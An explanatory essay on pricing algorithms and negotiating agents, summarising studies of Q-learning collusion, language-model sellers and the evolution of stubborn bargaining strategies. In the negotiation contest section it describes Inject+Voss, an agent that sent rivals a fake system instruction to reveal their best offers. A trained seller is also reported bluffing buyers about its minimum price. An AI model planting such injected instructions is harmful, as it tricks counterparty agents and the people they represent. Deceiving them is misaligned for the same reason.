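Sellers that both use Q-learning still have to choose its settings. In *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) let two sellers each choose a learning rate, a rate of random experimentation and a discount factor. With ten values for each, a seller had 1,000 possible settings, which makes a million pairings. They simulated each pairing 40 times, for 40,000 rounds each time. The products were identical, and a seller's payoff was its average profit over all the rounds, including those in which its algorithm was still learning.

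Only one pair of settings was an equilibrium, and in it both sellers used the same settings. In that equilibrium, the algorithms experimented in 28% of rounds and weighted next round's profit at only 22% of this round's. Their prices were noisy and only slightly above the competitive level. The most profitable pairings all matched a patient algorithm that learned fast and experimented a lot with a cautious, short-sighted one that learned slowly, and the cautious one earned more.

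Carissimo and colleagues conclude that when Q-learners hold steady high prices, as in the experiment by Calvano and colleagues, somebody must have chosen the two sellers' settings together. They call this orchestration and think regulators should treat it as collusion between the designers. Their evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion, because every setting in the simulation kept the rate of experimentation constant. The million pairings therefore can't show how a seller would do if it gradually stopped experimenting, as the sellers in Calvano and colleagues' experiment did. Lamba and Zhuk reached nearly the opposite result with sellers who can revise their algorithms after testing the rival's. In all of their equilibria, both sellers earn more than under competition.

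The equilibrium also changes when the payoff excludes what sellers earn while their algorithms are learning. Sellers then do best with a discount factor of 0.99 and random choices in 44% of rounds. A shop that trains its algorithm on live customers loses profit to its experiments, but a vendor that trains in simulation doesn't. The two would therefore select algorithms that learn differently, even if both judged them purely by profit.

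### Algorithms trained in advance

In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) study sellers that install a pricing policy already trained in simulation and choose how quickly it should keep adapting to the rival it meets. They evaluate this choice after 10,000 rounds, about three months if prices change every 15 minutes.

To build a payoff table, they trained 500 pairs of Q-learners until their policies stopped changing. They then sorted the policies by how much each earned with its training partner and how much it earned against an opponent that responded to it optimally. Competitive policies earned little with their partners. Fragile cooperators earned a lot with their partners but little against the optimal opponent, and robust cooperators earned a lot against both. Combining these three types with fast, medium and slow learning rates, and adding an untrained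 algorithm, gave ten strategies.

The researchers then drew one policy for each strategy and let every pair of strategies play from 100 random starting prices. They recorded each strategy's average profit against every other in a ten-by-ten grid. They repeated the procedure with 40 sets of policies, and never let a policy play against itself or the partner it had trained with. An equilibrium is a strategy, or a random mix of strategies, that a seller can't improve on when its rival chooses the same way. The table shows the most varied equilibrium for each set of costs.

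| Unit costs | Strategies in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Both 1 | 49% fast-learning fragile cooperators, 51% robust cooperators |
| Both 0.8 | 53% robust cooperators, 25% fragile cooperators, 23% competitive |
| 1 and 0.8 | High-cost seller: 76% robust, 24% fragile cooperators. Low-cost seller: all competitive |

When both costs were 1, two sellers playing this mix captured about half of the extra profit that a joint monopoly would make over the Nash outcome. In another equilibrium, both used fast-learning fragile cooperators and captured about 70%. So high prices can survive even though each seller chooses for itself. Lower costs weakened cooperation, probably because undercutting is more profitable when each extra sale earns more.

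With unequal costs, high prices no longer lasted. The low-cost seller had the most to gain from undercutting and chose to compete, and the high-cost seller protected itself with robust policies. Calvano and colleagues had reported that cooperation survives much larger differences in cost, but they gave both sellers the same settings, which a low-cost seller free to choose would reject.

The best learning rate depended on the policy it was paired with. Fragile cooperators did better if they learned fast, because they could stop a rival from exploiting them, while robust ones usually did better if they learned slowly and kept their existing policies. Selection on learning speed alone could therefore favor either faster or slower learning, depending on which policies vendors shipped.

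Luo and colleagues also tested language-model sellers built on GPT-5 mini, in shorter games of 50 rounds with four possible prices. Sellers with no earlier history mostly charged the competitive price. Two versions came close to the monopoly profit, against copies of themselves and against each other. Both had been given a record of earlier play, one against a robustly cooperative Q-learner and the other against a rule that copies its opponent's last price. A firm that copied such an agent's prompt without the record would probably not get the behavior that made the agent profitable. Luo and colleagues tested only six of the 24 versions in these games, so an untested version might do better than these two.

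### Language models against slower learners

Sellers considering a language model will want to know how it performs against the software their rivals already use. Bichler and colleagues tested both of their language-model agents. The price-naming agent sees every past price. The probability-setting agent sees only a summary of its own results and updates its probabilities every 25 periods to reduce the cost of running the model.

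Over 2,000 periods, the probability-setting agent earned 71% to 72% of the two sellers' combined profit against each of four standard learning algorithms. It did so by undercutting its rival, charging less in 57% to 60% of periods near the end of the games. Algorithms that learn only from their own profits can take 100,000 to 10 million periods to reach the competitive price, and they charge too much until then. The language model finds profitable prices below theirs within a few weeks' worth of periods.

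A simple formula may be able to replace most of this sophistication. Bichler and colleagues wrote a short one that keeps much of the previous pricing pattern, gives more weight to recently profitable prices and only occasionally tries higher ones. When the formula replaced the agent, prices ended up nearly the same. A competitor that worked out the formula could price much as the agent does without paying for the model.

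The advantage mostly disappears against rivals that calculate what every price would have earned, like the best-informed algorithms of Asker and colleagues. The price-naming agent took 63% of the profit against a slow learner, but only 29% against one of these faster learners, which kept its price a step or two lower. Against another, it earned 46% over all 100 periods but about 35% towards the end. These are mostly single runs. The researchers didn't report the same tests for the probability-setting agent, so its losses could be larger or smaller.

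Two language-model agents that name prices together earn about 85% of the monopoly profit, or roughly 42% each, while two that set probabilities earn about 5%, or 2.5% each. In one mixed market, the price-naming agent stayed at the highest price and earned 33% of the monopoly profit, while the probability-setting agent matched that price or charged slightly less and earned 65%.

If these figures were typical, each seller would again do best by choosing the kind its rival didn't have. But they may not be, because the mixed market was a single run, with a version of the probability-setting agent that updated every period and could see its rival's price. In another pairing of language models, the agent that undercut and took most of the profit with one model was left behind with another.

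### Rivals decide which algorithm is best

Biologists call a trait's success frequency-dependent when it changes with how common the trait is, and the success of pricing algorithms is often frequency-dependent too. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, studied UCB, an algorithm that scores each price by its average profit so far, adds a bonus for prices it has rarely tried, and charges the price with the highest score. Sellers that all ran the same version of UCB kept prices high, especially in markets with two or three sellers. When sellers using UCB competed with sellers using other algorithms, prices fell quickly to the Nash level.

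Luo and colleagues show that an untrained Q-learner would break up such a market. Its fitness depends on its competitors. It does badly against other Q-learners, because most trained policies exploit it, but it is the best reply to most of the UCB strategies they tested.

Carissimo and colleagues' market is an exception. Its equilibrium settings were the best reply to themselves and to most other settings, so a seller could choose them without knowing much about its rival. They should also be evolutionarily stable in a large population, since a newcomer with any other settings earns less against them. A market like this would have a single best disposition, which would keep prices close to competitive.

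None of these studies models a population in which sellers drop and copy algorithms. Carissimo and colleagues, Luo and colleagues, and Lamba and Zhuk compute equilibria between two sellers. Asker and colleagues and both of Bichler's teams run selected algorithms against each other and record the resulting prices. The laboratory experiment by Normann and colleagues comes closest to observing sellers choose. Its participants gave up a profitable algorithm as rivals who set prices manually undercut it, but they had only one algorithm to choose and could not pass it on.

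An equilibrium shows where a population could stay, but not whether it would get there or how long that would take. Luo and colleagues also report what each strategy earns against an equal mix of all ten, which is its fitness in a population that starts with equal shares. With Calvano and colleagues' demand figures, the best strategy earns only about 2% more than average when both costs are 1, so one round of copying would raise its share from 10% to 10.2%.

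A policy that leads early may also fall behind later. In another comparison, Luo and colleagues included some policies whose starting estimates were based on a cooperative rival and others whose estimates were more pessimistic. An optimistic fragile cooperator had the highest average payoff against an equal mix of policies, narrowly ahead of several robust ones. It is absent from the equilibrium, which consists entirely of pessimistic robust policies, because they exploit it. A firm that ran an early trial could therefore have good evidence for choosing the optimistic policy, but lose ground as the pessimistic ones spread.

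The undercutting rule can also lose its advantage when rivals adopt it. In Wang and colleagues' basic market, a shop whose rivals all use Q-learning earns 13% more with the rule than with Q-learning. If half of those rivals switch to the rule, the shop earns about 8% less with it than with Q-learning.

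## Would competition between vendors favour stubborn negotiating agents?

A stubborn negotiating agent doesn't adjust its demand to what the other side does. It does well against agents that give way and badly against agents as stubborn as itself, so stubbornness, like the undercutting rule, is an advantage while it is rare. How far it would spread also depends on what clients want from the vendors that build these agents, and on whether the other side can deal with someone else.

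### Ten units to divide

Suppose a buyer's agent and a seller's agent have 10 units of profit to divide. A tough agent always demands 7. A flexible agent splits 5–5 with another flexible agent, but accepts 3 when it sees that the other agent is tough. Two tough agents never agree, and both get nothing.

| | Other side is tough | Other side is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Tough agent gets | 0 | 7 |
| Flexible agent gets | 3 | 5 |

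In a population of flexible agents, a tough newcomer earns 7 while everyone else earns 5, so toughness spreads. If a share p of the population is tough, tough agents average 7(1 − p) and flexible ones average 5 − 2p. These are equal when p is 40%, where everyone earns 4.2, compared with 5 in an all-flexible population. The 0.8 difference comes from the 16% of negotiations in which two tough agents meet. Under the replicator equation, a tough minority of 1% passes 30% in the 15th round of copying.

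The 40% mix may not last. A newcomer that demands 9 would earn 5.4, because flexible agents accept even 1 rather than nothing. If agents demanding 9 replaced those demanding 7, they would settle at 80% of the population, and every agent would earn 1.8.

Stubborn agents can also keep greedier ones from spreading. In 1997 the economist Tore Ellingsen compared obstinate bargainers, whose demands don't depend on whom they face, with responsive ones, who adapt to the opponent they expect. He found that when the size of the pie is known, evolution favours obstinate bargainers who insist on half. In the example, if every agent demanded 5 and refused anything less, a newcomer demanding 7 would earn nothing. But flexible agents can gradually spread in such a population, because they also earn 5 there and get 3 instead of 0 when they meet a tough agent. Once flexible agents make up more than about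 71% of the population, tough ones can spread again.

### Knowing that the other side is tough

All of this assumes that flexible agents can tell which agents are tough. A flexible agent that misses the signs holds out for 5, and the deal fails. If flexible agents recognize tough ones 80% of the time, the tough share settles at 20% instead of 40%. Below about 71%, a tough newcomer earns less than 5 on average and dies out.

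In 2004, Aviad Heifetz and Ella Segev studied toughness in bargaining where neither side knows what the deal is worth to the other. Their tough bargainers act as if a deal were worth less to them than it is. Some toughness can evolve because the other side recognizes it and gives ground.

A simplified case shows why stubbornness raises profit only up to a point. Suppose a seller has no costs, buyers are equally likely to value its product at anything from 0 to 10, and the price always falls halfway between the buyer's value and the seller's apparent cost. An honest seller earns an average of 2.5 per buyer. A seller that acts as if its cost were 3.33 loses a third of its buyers, but the rest pay more, so it earns an average of 3.33 across all buyers, including those it lost. One that acts as if its cost were 8 loses so many buyers that its average falls to 1.7.

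In 2003, Dilip Abreu and Rajiv Sethi studied bargainers who can't see each other's type. Rational bargainers can then pretend to be stubborn and hold out, hoping that the other side gives in first. Abreu and Sethi assumed that rational behaviour lowers a bargainer's payoff because it is more sophisticated. However small this loss is, a population without any stubborn types can't be evolutionarily stable, since a simple type that makes the same demand avoids the loss. The assumption applies quite literally to language models, because an agent that reasons at length about its opponent uses more tokens than one with a fixed demand in its prompt.

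A vendor could make its agents' toughness known more easily than a single client could. If one vendor's agent bargains with thousands of suppliers and never concedes, suppliers will learn to recognize it. But an agent that can be tricked into revealing its limits can't bluff. One contestant in the negotiation contest run by Vaccaro and colleagues wrote an agent called Inject+Voss, which sent opponents what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from their opening offer to their best and final one. According to MIT Sloan, the agent told them it wouldn't see their answers. Inject+Voss was among the best in the contest at claiming value.

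### Patience as a setting

A firm can make a language model a tougher negotiator by telling it to be patient. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between language models over a supply contract. The seller made a product for $30 a unit, and the buyer resold it for $60. They took turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for at most ten rounds, and only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. The prompt told both agents each side's patience, meaning the fraction of its profit that remained after each extra round. With a patience of 0.9, a profit of $100 was worth $90 a round later, and with a patience of 0.4 it was worth $40.

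When the same model played both sides, buyers with a patience of 0.9 took 70.9% of the profit against sellers with a patience of 0.4. When these values were swapped, buyers took 40.2%. Fully rational buyers would have taken about 91% and 13% respectively, so the models split the profit more evenly than rational bargainers would.

Liang and Xu call patience the strongest driver of the split because it accounts for 90% of the variation that their design explains. But the design explains only about 15% of the total variation in buyers' shares across negotiations.

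A firm doesn't have to tell its agent the truth about its patience. A buyer that needs parts by Friday can instruct its agent to bargain as though it had all year, and this causes almost no delay because a round takes seconds. Liang and Xu find that the best patience setting varies by role and model. Their agents knew each other's patience, whereas a real supplier would have to infer it from the offers, so the experiment measures how much toughness helps when the other side knows about it.

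Patient agents rarely failed to agree, unlike the tough agents in the ten-unit example. When both sides had a patience of 0.9, they closed 98% of deals but took 3.39 rounds on average, the most of any setting. When two tough language models like these meet, the main drawback is delay. If a vendor's clients don't mind a few extra rounds, that delay won't do much to discourage toughness.

### Counterparties that can leave

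The flexible agents in the example accept 3 because their only alternative is nothing. If they could pay 1 unit to leave a tough partner and look for another, leaving would be worth about 4 while tough agents are rare, because the next partner would probably be flexible. Tough agents would then get nothing from anyone. Leaving would remain the better choice until half the population was tough, so the 40% mix would collapse and tough agents would disappear. A milder agent that demanded just under 6 could still spread. If leaving cost more than 2 units, flexible agents would accept 3 and toughness would spread as before.

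Jared Curhan, one of the contest's organizers, makes a similar point about warmth. He tells Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that it may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating however badly the other behaves.

A simulated freight market shows how much alternatives matter. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) built nine negotiating programs and ran them all at once as shippers, who need goods moved, and as carriers, who move them. Every shipper bargained with every carrier, and each side had six turns. A matching procedure then paired shippers with carriers. Shippers preferred the cheapest carrier and carriers the highest-paying shipper, so a carrier could agree on a price and still lose the load to a rival. The researchers ran three markets, including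 a balanced one in which all nine programs played on both sides. In each of the other two, they removed two programs from one side, rotating through all 36 possible pairs.

The table shows how often three of the carriers got a load and their average profit per negotiation above the route's reference price. A carrier without a load scored zero.

| Carrier's software | Balanced market | Carriers scarce | Shippers scarce |
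|---|---|---|---|
| Trained by reinforcement learning on one shipper at a time | 62%, $90 | 84%, $142 | 16%, $41 |
| Calculates the offer with the best expected result | 79%, $80 | 87%, $79 | 76%, $75 |
| Concedes on a fixed schedule | 93%, −$46 | 93%, −$19 | 94%, −$62 |

The trained carrier beat all eight rivals when carriers were scarce. When shippers were scarce, it lost most of its loads to carriers that asked for less. It is better described as demanding than stubborn, because it could lower its offers but accepted only bids that met its own target. During training it had never lost an agreed deal to a rival. The carrier that conceded on schedule almost always got a load but lost money on average.

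If firms copied the most profitable carrier's software in a year when trucks were short, most of them would get no loads in a year when trucks were plentiful. A vendor that reported profit per load would miss this problem, because the demanding carrier still earned roughly $250 on each load it got when shippers were scarce, compared with about $100 for the calculating one.

The researchers also trained a version against rival carriers. It still got loads in more than 91% of negotiations but earned only $29 to $36. The researchers traced the low earnings to a mismatch between training and use, because in training the agent had never had other negotiations under way at the same time. The result therefore doesn't show that training against rivals makes agents soft. The prices were invented, and the researchers work for Freight Technologies, which develops this kind of software.

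A supplier can also leave by not coming back. Suppose a supplier that gets 5 units from a deal has a 90% chance of returning the following year. The buyer then makes ten deals with it on average and earns 50 units in total. A buyer whose tough agent takes 7 each time needs suppliers to return at least 86% of the time to earn as much. If only half of them return, it earns 14. A vendor whose clients renew every month might never see this loss, because a supplier that decides to leave may not do so until its contract ends.

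### What vendors are paid for

Vendors compete for clients, who judge agents by what they can measure. In the ten-unit example, whether the tough or the flexible agent looks better depends on the measure. Each pair of numbers gives the tough agent's result first and the flexible agent's second.

| Share of tough agents | Units won per closed deal | Deals closed | Units won per negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
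| 10% | 7 and 4.8 | 90% and 100% | 6.3 and 4.8 |
| 40% | 7 and 4.2 | 60% and 100% | 4.2 and 4.2 |
| 70% | 7 and 3.6 | 30% and 100% | 2.1 and 3.6 |

Clients who judge agents by the price won in closed deals will always prefer the tough agent, even as fewer deals close, while clients who count deals will always prefer the flexible one. Only clients who average results over every negotiation, including the failures, will stop switching to tough agents once 40% of agents are tough.

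The choice of measure matters just as much for a seller trained by reinforcement learning. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, trained an open language model with 30 billion parameters to sell a product to one of three buyers, who couldn't see each other's conversations. The seller could send seven messages in total, with at most three to any one buyer. Its reward was the share it captured of the gap between its cost and the list price. It got zero for failing to sell and −1 for offering or accepting a price below cost.

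The model first learned not to sell at a loss. It then closed more deals, but at prices barely above cost. After about 30 of the 72 training steps, it started to hold out for the list price and work out which buyer could pay most. In one conversation, the trained model was selling a product that cost it $18.75 and was listed at $34.99. It repeatedly told buyers that it could not go below the list price, but it was bluffing, and it accepted $32.50 from a buyer who had first bid $10.45 and then $18. Before training, the model had sold this product for $19.

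In the standard test, the trained seller closed 82.8% of deals and captured 70% of the available profit in those deals. The best untrained model, GPT-5.1 with high reasoning, closed 68% and captured 18%. The second test had five buyers, who could open with any bid.

| Seller | Deals closed | Share of available profit, closed deals | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 70.7% | 77% | 0.54 |
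| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 95.1% | 42% | 0.40 |
| Kimi K2.6, with reasoning | 96.0% | 31% | 0.30 |

A client who judged agents by the number of deals they made would choose Kimi, while one who judged them by profit would choose the trained model. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining*, found a similar pattern with agents built on Bayesian statistics, which made aggressive proposals that others often rejected but still earned more than people or language models.

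The trained seller had an easier task than it would have in a real market, because no other seller competed for its buyers and the buyers had stopped learning before its training began. The carrier trained on one shipper at a time also did well until rivals could take its loads. A vendor that trains its agents this way would reward them for holding out without penalising them for the deals they can lose by doing so in a real market.

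Clients may also consider speed. In the freight study, DeepSeek-R1, a 70-billion-parameter language model, got a load in only about 3% of negotiations because its answers usually took longer than the 90-second limit on the researchers' computer. An agent this slow can look stubborn to the other party, since it rarely accepts an offer.

Judging agents by how many deals they close can reward those that agree to anything. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an agent that agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone when its user hoped to spend $500. Among the agreements Liang and Xu observed, 19.2% of those made by the weakest tier of models lost money for one side, compared with none of those made by the strongest tier.

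### What the contest found

A contest run by Vaccaro and colleagues, with 278 participants, is the largest test of whether tough negotiating agents do better. GPT-4.5 rated each agent's prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness and firmness). In the final round, every agent met every other agent twice in three kinds of negotiation, over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The researchers estimated how each trait related to the results, holding the other constant.

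Warm agents earned more overall because they reached more deals, though their deals in the rental and job negotiations had slightly worse terms than those of cold agents. Dominant agents got better terms but talked for longer and failed to agree more often. In the chair negotiation, they did better overall even with the failures counted. MIT Sloan reports that an agent called "The Art of the Deal", instructed to use ruthless tactics, did poorly because other agents kept walking away from it.

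So selection in this population would have favoured warmth, but it wouldn't have removed toughness, because the two traits varied independently. The agent that behaved like a therapist was also instructed to get "every drop of value" out of the deal, and it did well on both counts. A vendor could sell an agent that is friendly in tone and firm on price. Dominance is also not quite the same as stubbornness, since an assertive agent may still lower its demand.

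The contest's ranking also favoured niceness. It gave credit for the impression an agent left on its counterpart, so contestants had a reason to be pleasant that a purchasing manager might not have. Inject+Voss claimed a lot of value but was in the bottom 12% on that measure. Another rule ought to have helped ruthless agents, because each negotiation was a one-off with no reputation carried over. The researchers also didn't assign warmth at random, so people who wrote warm prompts may simply have written better prompts in other ways.

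### One vendor on both sides

A vendor that supplies both the buyer and the seller gains nothing from moving units between them. In the ten-unit example, a flexible pair and a mixed pair each share 10 units, while a tough pair gets none. If the vendor earns a fraction of its clients' profits, it wants to keep tough agents from meeting each other.

It can do this without making every agent flexible. If all buyers' agents are tough and all sellers' agents are flexible, every deal closes, buyers earn 7 and sellers earn 3. No seller gains by switching to a tough agent alone, because it would then earn nothing. The same arrangement can arise without a shared vendor. When firms choose buying agents and selling agents separately, the 40% mix is unstable, and a small initial difference grows until one side is all tough and the other all flexible. Sellers could escape this arrangement by switching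 together, by going to buyers with flexible agents, or by choosing a vendor that serves only sellers.

In a demonstration called Project Deal, Anthropic supplied Claude agents that traded its employees' personal belongings with each other. According to Liang and Xu, the more capable agents sold for more and bought for less. A vendor that supplies both sides profits from selling upgrades to each. When OpenAI's GPT-5-mini played both sides, the buyer took 41.9% of the profit. Upgrading the buyer to GPT-5.2 raised its share to 52.3%, but once the seller upgraded too, the buyer's share fell to 37.9%, less than it had before paying for the upgrade.

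Vendors' models also differ in how hard they bargain. Liang and Xu paired the strongest models from three companies in 1,440 negotiations, all of which ended in agreement. Averaged over both roles, Gemini 3 Pro took about 57% of the profit, GPT-5.2 about 49% and Qwen3-Max about 44%. Gemini claimed 82% to 92% of the profit in its first offer. If firms copied the most successful bargainer, they would all switch to Gemini, and each would then average 50%. Stanford HAI reports a much smaller effect in retail price negotiations, where buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more.

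### Commercial use

Commercial negotiating agents seem to work mostly for large buyers. Walmart uses software from the vendor Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, and Liang and Xu list Boeing and BP among the clients of other procurement vendors. Some agents work for smaller traders, such as Alibaba's Accio, which negotiates prices with suppliers, and FishBargain, which haggles for individual sellers on the second-hand marketplace Xianyu.

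If toughness becomes established on one side, it is more likely to be the buyers'. Large buyers adopt these agents first, and many of their suppliers can't easily replace them as customers. Sellers' agents that could bargain as hard are still less common.

Walmart's published results point the other way. A 2022 Harvard Business Review article, co-written by a Walmart executive, reports that in its first trial the company hoped to reach agreement with 20% of the suppliers it approached. It reached agreement with 64%, saving 1.5% on average. Walmart was using the software on suppliers that its own staff had no time to negotiate with, so every deal was a gain over the standard terms. An agent that insisted on saving 5% might have looked better on each contract it won, but it would have missed a target based on the share of suppliers who agreed.
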